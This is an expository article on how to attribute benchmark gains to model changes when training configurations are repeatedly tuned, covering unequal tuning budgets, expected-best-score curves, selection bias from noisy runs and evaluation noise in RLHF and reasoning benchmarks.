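# Attributing measured gains to model changes when training setups are repeatedly tuned

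## What is being attributed: model changes, training configurations and measured gains

In machine learning, attributing a gain means finding out which of the differences between two trained models accounts for the difference in their scores. This is hard mostly because teams rarely change one thing at a time. Suppose a team adds a new loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) to its language model. The old learning rate no longer works well, so the team tries a few dozen other settings, adjusts the mix of training data, and ends up with a model that scores four points higher on a benchmark. In its write-up, the team credits the loss function. That may be right, but the four-point gain isn't enough to establish it, because the team also changed the learning rate and the training data.

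*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) collects calls from that period for researchers to identify the source and size of the gains they report. It also describes how LSTMs (a kind of neural network then common for text) beat newer designs once researchers tuned them enough, although earlier publications had reported the opposite.

### The development loop

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for engineers, splits ordinary development into four repeating steps: pick a goal for the next round of experiments, design and run the round, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the candidate change. Whatever the team keeps becomes the starting point for the next round. After thirty rounds, the current version differs from the original in many places, and each change was kept because a score went up with the rest of the model and training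 setup as it was at the time.

The loop is easiest to see in automated systems. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gave an AI agent a small language-model training script to improve overnight. The agent edits the script, trains for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the edit and repeats, running about 12 experiments an hour. It can change the architecture, optimizer and batch size. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) similarly describes such systems as proposing changes, running full training jobs and keeping the changes that improve the metric. A system following this rule can keep a change without determining why the metric improved.

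In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a loop of this kind trial by trial. Over 1,197 trials on three training tasks, the agents kept 45 edits. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. On one task, training a small language model called NanoChat-D12, the benchmark score rose 38.7% over 200 trials, from 0.1618 to 0.2244. During those trials, an agent replaced a slow attention routine with a faster one, and later proposals used the saved time to train on more text. The resulting improvement is in a sense due to both changes, because the faster routine made time for the extra text.

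Ning and colleagues claim only that the loop improved the whole recipe, which their figures support. Trouble would start if someone lifted one edit out of the log and hung the 38.7% on it. (They also cite MLGym-Bench, an earlier benchmark for research agents, whose authors found that gains often came from hyperparameters rather than from new algorithms or architectures.)

A training configuration is every setting that fixes a training run: hyperparameters, data mixture, code version and stopping point. *Tunability* (2018) makes the usual distinction between hyperparameters, which must be set before the run, and the model's ordinary parameters, which training determines. The model change is the one alteration being tested, such as a new loss function, algorithm, dataset or reward model, and the baseline is the version without it. Whether a choice belongs to the model change or the configuration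 depends on the experiment. Google's guide gives the example of the activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer), which one team may be testing while another holds it constant to test something else.

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. Google warns that two runs with the same hyperparameters but different seeds can differ by a statistically significant margin, so a single score is one sample from a range of possible scores.

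The score also depends on the evaluation data. A development set (or validation set) is data that the team consults while choosing configurations. A held-out set is data that played no part in any choice made during development. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how labs "hillclimb", making a model incrementally better at a set of target benchmarks, traditionally with a mix of training, development and held-out sets. He adds that outsiders cannot know which public benchmarks a lab trained on and which it held out. Whether data is held out depends on how the team used it, so nobody can tell by inspecting the data itself. How much harm it does to tune on held-out data is debatable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports, from 36,000 trained model variants, that rankings rarely change if all the models under comparison had their hyperparameters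 tuned on the same data. This finding doesn't cover a team that tunes only its new method.

### RLHF, DPO and automatically checkable answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. It has three steps, each with its own configuration.

The work begins with supervised fine-tuning. A team takes a language model that has learned only to continue text and trains it on good example answers until it follows instructions.

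Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, human labellers pick the better one, and a separate model learns from their choices to score answers. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices through the difference in reward:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

People choose the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two.

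In the last step the language model, which researchers now call the policy, writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO and GRPO are two such algorithms. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this step as a reward minus a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

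The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from the start of the process. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from it, and β sets how strong the penalty for moving is. In practice, training subtracts the penalty from each answer's reward. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times likelier under the policy loses about 0.23 of reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

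DPO (direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced) gets rid of the reward model and the sampling loop. The shortcut is algebraic. For any reward function, the policy that best meets the goal above has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(reward / β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the reward equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss function that a team can compute from stored preference pairs:

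−log σ(β × log-ratio of the preferred answer − β × log-ratio of the rejected answer)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint is still present, but is now implicit in the use of the reference model. Strictly speaking, DPO involves no reinforcement learning, though people often classify it as RLHF.

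Much of the recent evidence on tuning and noise comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which differs from RLHF in its reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLVR as training in which a task-specific verifier supplies the reward, which works where a program can check correctness, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem or code that has to run. The training loop looks much like the last step of RLHF and often uses the same algorithms. However, an RLHF reward model is a learned approximation of human preferences, while a verifier checks the answer directly, though sometimes wrongly because of bugs. Findings about seeds, learning rates and selection in RLVR probably carry over to RLHF reasonably well, but findings about how far to trust the reward need more care.

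### The measured gain, in five numbers

The measured gain is the figure that a write-up usually reports:

measured gain = score(new method, new configuration) − score(old method, old configuration)

The difficulty arises because both terms on the right change at once. In the following invented example, each score is an average over enough seeds that noise doesn't matter.

| Method | Configuration | Score |
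| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 60.0 |
| New | New | 64.0 |
| New | Old | 61.0 |
| Old | New | 62.5 |
| Old | Best found in its own equal search | 63.2 |

The measured gain is 64.0 − 60.0 = 4.0 points, which the team can report from the top two rows alone. The other three rows require extra runs.

The gain is smaller when the configuration is held fixed. The new method adds 1.0 point in the old configuration (61.0 against 60.0) and 1.5 in the new one (64.0 against 62.5). Retuning adds more, raising the old method's score by 2.5 points and the new method's by 3.0. The 4.0-point gain therefore splits into 1.0 for the method and 3.0 for retuning if the team changes the method first, or 1.5 and 2.5 if it changes the configuration first. The 0.5-point difference between these splits is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present.

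In the last row, the old method gets as large a search as the new method had. It scores 63.2, and the new method's advantage falls to 0.8.

The 0.8-point gain is smaller than both fixed-configuration figures because the team found the new configuration by searching for settings that suit the new method. The old method does fairly well with those settings, but gains another 0.7 points with settings of its own. If the search for the old method's settings had reached 64.5, the new method would have lost by half a point overall while still winning in both shared configurations, without any contradiction.

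### Two questions, and when to ask them

The figures of 1.0 and 1.5 measure the effect of the change at a fixed configuration, while 0.8 is the difference between the methods when each is at its best.

Google's guide sorts hyperparameters into three groups. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect a team wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the team must optimize separately for each option to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, so the result might not hold at other values. A fixed-configuration comparison treats every setting except the model change as fixed, while a comparison with each side tuned to its best treats the important settings as nuisance hyperparameters.

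Measuring a gain with the configuration fixed makes sense when a team will keep that configuration. Retuning may require too much compute. Lambert notes that single ablation runs in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. A team that can't retune and wants to add the new method to its existing setup should expect to gain 1.0 point. If it has already moved to the new configuration and is considering removing the method to simplify its code, it should expect to lose 1.5 points.

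The right way to test whether one method is better than another is to compare each at its best, because whoever adopts either method will presumably tune it. Google treats the learning rate and other optimizer settings as nuisance hyperparameters by default, since they tend to interact most with other changes. In a test of weight decay, a common technique that keeps a model's weights small, the baseline without it should have its learning rate "equally well tuned". Each side's best is always just the best that a given search found, and Google warns that the more settings a team tries to tune for each side, the greater the risk that it tunes some of them badly and reaches the wrong conclusion.

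Sometimes the fixed-configuration question has no clear answer. Two optimizers may both have a setting called the learning rate, but Google cautions that good values for it typically differ by orders of magnitude between them. Switching from PPO to DPO makes the problem worse, because DPO has no sampling loop and so can't use the settings that govern sampling.

The early history of DPO shows how one carried-over setting can hide a method's potential. By Lambert's account, the paper came out in May 2023, but no clearly influential model used the method until that autumn, when a few breakthrough releases appeared, "all contingent on finding a better, lower learning rate". Lambert worked on two of those models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, so he has first-hand knowledge but also a stake in the account. A team that had tried DPO at the higher rate could have measured its effect there correctly and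 still learned little about what DPO can do.

The 4.0-point difference is the relevant one if a team can only choose between shipping the old package and shipping the new one. But a team that can also retune the old method can get 3.2 of those points without any new code, which leaves a gain of 0.8 points from the added complexity. Google recommends adopting only changes whose improvement outweighs the complexity they add.

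### A misattributed gain and an unreal one

The example so far shows a real gain credited to the wrong cause. The new package does score 4.0 points higher, but it is a mistake to attribute that gain to the method.

*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) measures the effects of individual edits to an agent's design, rather than changes to its training. Two automated optimizers each improved MapGPT, a navigation agent, through a package of several edits. The full packages raised its success rate on held-out episodes by 5.6 and 6.6 percentage points. The researchers then added each surviving edit alone to the frozen baseline. In each package, one edit to how the agent processes its observations accounted for most or all of the gain (5.7 and 5.2 points alone), while the other edits contributed between −3.6 and +0.3 points. The optimizers' own credit assignment had not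 separated the useful edits from the others they selected.

A gain can also fail to be real, meaning that the score went up but the model got no better at what the score is supposed to measure. This can happen because the team picked the luckiest of many noisy runs, or because its choices came to fit the quirks of the development set. To check a measure of whether gains transfer beyond the development score, *Beneath the Diff* (2026) uses 12 known-good edits from published training recipes and 8 edits designed to affect only the development score. Those 8 include an ordering of examples specific to one slice of the development data and answer templates tuned to it.

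*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a credible gain: the score has to reflect the ability it is meant to test, the gain has to come from the change under study, and it has to hold up when someone repeats the comparison. A misattributed gain fails the second condition but can meet the other two. An experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest of the configuration fixed can still produce an unreal gain, which fails the first or third condition.

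The two errors therefore need different checks. If the team in the example reruns its old and new packages with twenty new seeds on fresh data, it will again get a gain close to 4.0, but it will learn nothing about how much of that gain the new method contributed.

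## When the new method is tuned more than the baseline

A team that tunes its new method more than the baseline can measure a real gain and credit it to the wrong cause. This rarely involves bad faith. People developing a new loss function may spend months with it, fixing whatever goes wrong and finding out which learning rates work. They may run the baseline only a few times, shortly before publication, with default settings from someone else's code. Some or all of the new model's lead then comes from the extra tuning.

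### Expected best score and the tuning budget

A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations (or the amount of compute) that a team spends looking for good settings for it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how the best score should grow with that budget. Suppose the team draws n configurations at random from fixed ranges, trains a model with each and keeps the best. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

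P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one score ≤ v)^n

The expected best score adds up the possible scores, each weighted by the probability that it turns out to be the best:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(one score ≤ v)^n − P(one score < v)^n)

Suppose two methods are equally good, meaning that their scores across configurations follow the same normal distribution, with mean 60 and standard deviation 2. Suppose also that rerunning a configuration always gives the same score, so there is no variation between seeds. The expected best score for each method then depends only on how many configurations the team tries.

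| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 61.7 |
| 10 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 64.1 |
| 100 | 65.0 |
| 300 | 65.8 |

Suppose the two methods are identical, but the team tries three configurations of the baseline and thirty of the new method. It should expect best scores of about 61.7 for the baseline and 64.1 for the new method, an apparent gain of 2.4 points. The new method will come out ahead about 91% of the time, because each of the 33 runs is equally likely to be the top one and 30 of them use the new method. Even if the new method were two points worse in every configuration, its best score would still be slightly higher on average, at 62.1 compared with 61.7.

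The 64.1 is a real result, since the team found a configuration that good and can keep using it. The team would probably have found an equally good one for the baseline with another 27 runs.

The table also suggests that the first few extra baseline runs help most. Going from three trials to ten closes 1.4 of the 2.4 points, so a modest search is far better than none. The gap grows with the spread of scores across configurations, and three trials against thirty produces a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) simulated hyperparameter searches with a standard deviation of 7 points, at which the same imbalance would produce a gap of more than 8 points.

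A real team doesn't know the distribution of scores, but it can estimate the expected best score from runs it already has. For a budget of n runs, the estimate is a weighted average of the scores from B existing runs, sorted from worst to best, where the run in position i has weight (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n. With four runs that scored 58, 60, 61 and 63, the weights for a budget of two are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 61.5.

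That is slightly too low, because these weights allow a search of two runs to pick the same run twice. Averaging the better score over the six pairs of different runs gives 61.8. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original estimate is biased downwards and proposed the second calculation instead. In one of their simulations, with 25 runs per method, the original estimate put the weaker of two text classifiers ahead on average for budgets of 20 to 25. They also found that 95% confidence intervals built by resampling the runs, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

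Dodge and colleagues (2021) accept that the original estimator is biased but still recommend it over the unbiased one. The unbiased estimate varies more from one set of runs to the next, and when they compared two sentiment classifuers using 15 to 30 trials each, it favored the worse classifier more often than the original did. The choice of estimator matters less when a team has many more runs than the budget it is estimating for, and with 100 runs per classifier the two gave very similar estimates. With either estimator, an estimated best-of-25 from only 25 runs is unreliable.

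### What retuning did to published gains

An early example is a 2018 study by Lucic and others of generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading kind of image generator. Dodge and colleagues (2019) cite it among several studies that found competing methods roughly comparable, with no clear winner even against baselines.

Recommender systems are a better-documented case. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, re-examined results on MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings on which researchers had reported five years of steady progress. Methods are usually compared by the root mean square error of their predicted ratings, so lower is better. Bayesian matrix factorization, an old method that represents each user and film as a list of numbers, had an error of 0.8197 in work that used it as a baseline, while the best new method had reached 0.7634.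 When Rendle and colleagues set up the old method carefully, its error was 0.7633.

The rerun improved the old method's result by 0.056, whereas one of the new methods from 2013 and the best method from 2017 differed by only 0.018.

Statistical tests would not have revealed this. One earlier paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the poorly configured baseline, but as Rendle and colleagues point out, this measures variation within one setup, and a bad setup can give very consistent results. Their rerun shows that setup alone could account for the whole published gap between the best new method and this baseline. It doesn't prove that the old method is as good as the new ones, since they admit that the new ones might also improve with more careful tuning.

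In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) retuned both the specialized methods and the baseline. They compared eight methods for classifying images from very little training data, all published between 2017 and 2021, with an ordinary classifier on six datasets. Each method got 100 or 250 tuning trials, depending on the dataset, and was scored on separate test data. The ordinary classifier beat seven of the eight specialized methods and was competitive with the remaining one.

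Earlier papers had often run that baseline with default settings. On one small dataset, typical defaults gave about 46% accuracy, while the best combination of learning rate and weight decay gave about 58%. Brigato and colleagues chose that combination by its accuracy on the test set, so the 58% is probably slightly too high, but it is very unlikely to be 12 points too high. The study was also somewhat unfair to one of the new methods, because the researchers couldn't reconstruct its custom loss functions and ran its architecture without them.

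Results also depend on who does the tuning. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020), 31 people each spent up to two hours tuning the same small image classifier, which had 15 adjustable hyperparameters, with the same hardware and seed. The researchers then trained each person's final choice ten times with different seeds and measured test accuracy. Accuracy rose with experience (a rank correlation of 0.60), but it could differ by 5% even among experts, meaning people with more than nine months of practice. This is a small study of one model on one task. Still, the inventors of a new method are experts in that method and may be closer to novices with the baseline, so spending the same number of hours tuning each might not make the searches equally good.

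Automated development can have the same trouble with baselines. In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), AI agents rewrote GPU code to make it faster. The best version of one routine ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the baseline from which the search started, so the choice of baseline accounts for a factor of about five in the headline speedup. This is one routine in a single-author preprint, and it concerns speed rather than model quality.

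### One configuration for both sides

Comparing the new method and the baseline in the same configuration is still unfair if that configuration happens to suit one of them better, even though neither gets more tuning than the other.

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, tested this for a change in training data. Researchers commonly judge data for instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on example answers) by the model it produces. Moon and colleagues compared LIMA, 1,000 examples carefully curated by people, with Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest entries in a larger collection. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on each dataset in 16 settings, combining two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then judged the models' answers to three sets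 of prompts.

Alpaca-Longest did better in some settings and LIMA in others. A researcher could have picked any of the 16 settings without attracting much notice. Among ten earlier studies that trained the same model on about 1,000 examples, learning rates varied by a factor of five and batch sizes by a factor of sixteen. Most of the ten used three passes through the data, whereas the best settings in the new experiment used fifteen.

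The result is narrower than it may sound, though. At the best settings that Moon and colleagues found, Alpaca-Longest was arguably better, which agrees with the paper that introduced it. Arbitrary settings could reverse the verdict, but tuning supported the original one. (Their ranking of settings is a bit shaky too. For LIMA, on one set of 180 prompts, one of the two best settings beat the reference setting by only 89 wins to 83.)

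### When the old method has the head start

A shared configuration often comes from years of work on the old method. The comparison is then biased against the new method rather than in its favor.

The table above shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose people have tried 300 configurations of the old method over the years, for an expected best score of 65.8. An equally good new method with 30 trials has an expected best of 64.1, so a new method could be 1.5 points better in every configuration and still lose narrowly. The disadvantage may be much larger if the team only runs the new method in the old method's best configuration. In the extreme case, where the settings that suit one method are unrelated to those that suit the other, this amounts to a single random trial, with an expected score of 60.0 for an equally good method.

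Rendle and colleagues' account of the Netflix Prize shows how much researchers can improve the results of an unchanged method. The contest offered a prize for reducing the error of Netflix's own recommender system by 10%. An early entry using plain matrix factorization had an error of about 0.93, and later researchers got the same basic model down to 0.8998. The two errors were measured on different portions of the data, and errors on the second are typically about 0.007 lower, so the true improvement was nearer 0.023. By comparison, the contest's leaders reduced their error by less than 0.010 in the year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. A new method tuned for one weekend would have been at a large disadvantage, even if the idea behind it was good.

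DPO's slow start, when people were using too high a learning rate, looks like a case of this. Settings tuned for a full method can also mislead when a team removes part of it. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a vision-language model that generates its own practice examples. One component decides how many examples to make for each question, and another filters them by difficulty. The full system improved benchmark scores by 6.39% on average. The improvement was 4.35% with both components off and 3.27% with only the filter on, so the filter appeared to do harm. Kaya and colleagues had tuned the filter's thresholds jointly with the other component, and they expect that retuning would restore the filter's benefit. They didn't test this, so the filter itself may be harmful.

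### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

Uneven budgets do little damage if almost any sensible configuration works, and a great deal if only a few do. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure one part of this. They first rescale the scores on each task, so that the 5th percentile of observed results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Then they compute:

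sensitivity = average of the best scores on each task − best average score of any one configuration

In an invented example with two tasks, configuration A scores 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.8 and 0.7. Someone who tunes separately for each task uses A on the first and B on the second, for an average of 0.95. Someone who must use one configuration for both does best with C, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.20.

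Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to variants of PPO in more than 4.3 million training runs on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or swim. The variants normalized the inputs or the learning signals, which many people had expected to make PPO easier to tune. The variants that improved the tuned score also increased sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the score of the best single configuration, so if a change raises the tuned score by 0.10 and sensitivity by 0.15, the single-configuration score falls by 0.05. Such a change would help people who retune for every task but hurt those who want to keep the same settings across tasks. Adkins and colleagues suggest showing these trade-offs by plotting tuned score against sensitivity, with the original algorithm in the centre. They also propose counting how many hyperparameters someone has to tune to get close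 to peak performance.

The sensitivity measure doesn't measure how hard it is to find a good configuration. A method has zero sensitivity if one excellent configuration works on every task, even if only one random draw in a thousand would find it.

### The case for and against equal budgets

The obvious remedy is to give both methods the same tuning budget. Anand and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the baseline, and doing so removes the gap in the opening example. Both methods have an expected best of 64.1 with thirty trials each and 61.7 with three each.

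Dodge and colleagues (2019) give a useful rule for interpreting published comparisons in which the tuning budgets differ. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the conclusion stands, since tuning the winner more wouldn't reverse it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the method, the budget or both could be responsible. They give the example of an LSTM that had received 1,500 rounds of tuning. If a new model beat it with a smaller budget, that would be evidence for the new model, but a loss could be due to the difference in tuning.

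It is less obvious whether the two methods should get equal numbers of trials or equal compute. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a convolutional neural network (CNN) at judging the sentiment of film reviews. One training run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the CNN, so equal trials would give the CNN 25 times the training time. In the time the CNN takes for two trials, logistic regression could run fifty. (Logistic regression ran on an ordinary laptop-class processor and the CNN on a GPU.) For large reinforcement learning runs, compute is usually the limiting resource, so equalizing compute seems more sensible. But a method that needs much more compute per run could then get hardly any search.

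Search ranges cause a subtler problem because they reflect knowledge from earlier work. Dodge and colleagues searched for the CNN's learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.1, a range of five factors of ten. If good values lie within just one of those factors, a random draw has a one-in-five chance of landing there, and three draws have a 49% chance of finding a good value. Someone who already knows the method might search only two factors of ten, which raises the chance to 88% with the same three trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much past experience has narrowed the ranges for popular models, and say there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

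Some settings are never part of the search. Rendle and colleagues mention recentring the data, shuffling it, stopping early and choosing the right initialization as things that an experienced user does without thinking and may not bother to report. More trials won't help if they all omit a necessary step. New methods also tend to have extra hyperparameters. In Brigato and colleagues' benchmark, the specialized methods had to search their own settings as well as the shared ones, with no extra trials for the larger space. That could explain part of the baseline's strong result, although needing a larger search is also a disadvantage of those methods.

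Equal budgets can hide one model's advantage in the same way. In the film-review comparison, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to about ten trials, and the CNN did after that. After fifty trials each, the best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the CNN. A comparison at fifty trials gives both models the same budget, but a team that can run only five trials should choose logistic regression.

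Kaya and colleagues tuned their method and the competing reinforcement learning methods on the same validation data, set a common limit on runtime, and reported each method's best result within that limit. They didn't match runtimes exactly, because more computation sometimes lowers accuracy and exact matching would replace a method's best configuration with a weaker one. That is a good argument about the computation used to run a method, but sharing a validation set doesn't equalize the effort spent finding each method's settings.

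### Plotting the best score against the budget

A team can plot each method's expected best score at every budget up to the number of runs it has, as Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommend, so it doesn't have to choose one budget for the comparison. In the opening example, the two equally good methods have the same curve, and the 2.4-point gain is the difference between its values at three and thirty trials.

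When the methods do differ, readers can see where the curves cross and look up the result for their own budget. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of feeding word representations to a classifier, with training time as the budget. Simple word vectors (GloVe) were best for budgets under two hours. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo, a pretrained language model, was best with its weights frozen. At ten days, training ELMo's weights as well was better. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing was preferable, which was right for the middle budgets.

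A curve also lets readers estimate how much tuning a published score probably required. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the expected best score of a simple word-overlap baseline matched its published score after two trials. The model proposed by the dataset's creators needed twenty. This is consistent with the original comparison having tuned the proposed model more than the baseline, though the proposed model may just be harder to tune. With larger budgets, all the models scored well above their published results, and which model scored best depended on the budget.

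A team that searched at random and kept its scores can draw the curve without extra training. The curve still depends on the chosen ranges, and it stops at the number of runs available. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to most everyday development, where a person or an AI agent picks each configuration after seeing how the previous one did. A team working this way can plot its best score so far, but that only shows how one search went, and another might have gone quite differently.

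Many published papers don't report enough information to make even that plot. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a major language-processing conference. They found that 74% of the papers gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and only 8% gave the ranges searched.

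## Picking the best of many noisy runs

The calculation of expected best scores assumed that a configuration gets the same score on every run. Real scores vary between runs, so a team that picks the top run is selecting partly for luck, and the score tends to drop when the team trains the model again. The overstatement that results from reporting the top run's own score is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

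### How far the top score overstates the winner

Suppose a team tries 20 configurations that are all equally good, with a true score of 60. Noise in each measured score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is:

60 + 1.87 × 2 = 63.7

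Against a baseline with a well-measured score of 60, the team would report a gain of 3.7 points that was entirely due to noise. The arithmetic is the same as for the tuning budget, but there the gain was real because the spread came from differences between configurations. The team can't tell these cases apart from twenty single-run scores, so it has to rerun some configurations.

Averaging five seeds per configuration divides the noise by √5, to 0.89 points, and cuts the overstatement to 1.7 points. This takes 100 runs instead of 20.

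Usually the configurations do differ. Let their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, with the noise still at 2. The variances add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, and the winner's expected lead over the average configuration is 1.87 × 2.24 = 4.2 points. How much of that is real depends on how much of the variance is real:

real share of the lead = true variance / total variance = 1 / 5

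On average, 0.8 points of the lead are real and 3.3 are luck. Any particular winner may do better or worse than that.

| Configurations | Seeds for each | Winner's measured lead | Real part of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The second and third rows each use 100 runs. Trying more configurations gives a better score but a worse model than repeating each configuration.

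An automated loop that keeps an edit whenever the score beats the previous best has the same problem. If an agent makes 100 useless edits and trains once after each, the first edit has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline's score, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. On average, the agent would keep about four edits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, its best score would rise by about 5 points, which would look like steady progress in the log.

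If the team also picks the baseline's best run out of 20, the two overstatements cancel on average, provided both methods are equally noisy. The difference between the two best scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

### Where the noise comes from

A repeat averages out only the kinds of noise that change between one repeat and the next.

| Source | What changes | What reduces it |
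| --- | --- | --- |
| Training seed | Initial weights, data order and, in reinforcement learning, the answers that the policy samples while training | Training again with new seeds |
| Output sampling | The answers that the finished model happens to generate | Evaluating the same model several times |
| Test questions | Which questions the test contains | More questions |
| Hardware and software | Rounding, prompt templates, the code that extracts answers | The same setup for both sides |

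Even a narrow confidence interval can therefore leave out the largest source of noise. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO to train five small language models on each of three text collections. A reward model scored their answers to 200 held-out prompts before and after PPO. The largest gain among the fifteen combinations was 1.355 points of reward, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.10.

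That interval follows from the spread of rewards across the prompts, which had a standard deviation of 4.14 before PPO and 3.48 after it:

standard error = √((4.14² + 3.48²) / 200) = 0.38

interval = 1.355 ± 1.96 × 0.38

This calculation doesn't include variation between training seeds. With 20,000 prompts the interval would shrink to about ±0.07, but it would still describe only one trained model. If the gain varied across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.0 (an invented figure, since the study doesn't measure it), the standard error would be √(0.38² + 1.0²) = 1.07, and the interval would run from about −0.7 to 3.5.

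Haque and colleagues state that they calculated their intervals from the prompts "rather than from repeated seeds". Their conclusion that the gains are not due to sampling variation is fair for the sampling of prompts, but the gains could still reflect a lucky training run. The 1.355 is also the largest of fifteen results, so a reader who quotes it alone is reporting only the best one.

### Re-evaluating published gains in mathematics

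*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured evaluation noise without training any new models. It ran each of nine published models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three mathematics tests, using 20 different seeds for generating answers. AIME'24 has 30 competition questions and AMC'23 has 40, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points on the first and 2.5 on the second. The third test, MATH500, has 500 questions.

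A single model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23. The study describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but the standard deviations in its main results are at most 8.9 on AIME'24, so the larger figures are probably ranges.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Someone who evaluated it 20 times and reported only the best result would expect to get nearly 38% without changing the model. That is higher than the average score of any of the nine models that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on tests this small. The published evaluations they reviewed had used between one and 64 answers per question.

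Averaging ten evaluations would cut the standard deviation due to output sampling from 4.8 points to 1.5, but it wouldn't reduce the error due to the choice of questions. If the 30 questions were a random draw from a large pool, and a model solved 28.7% of that pool, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points, from both sources together. Without output sampling, √(8.3² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points remain. Only some of this cancels when two models answer the same questions, because different questions are easy for different models. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples.

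Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME'24, one model's score differed by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6. Hardware can affect scores through small numerical differences, but some of this spread is probably sampling noise. With ten seeds per cluster, the study's default for this test, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of the five clusters' scores. The evidence on evaluation software is also mixed. One model scored 26.6 with each of two software packages, while another scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other, and each score was averaged over only three seeds.

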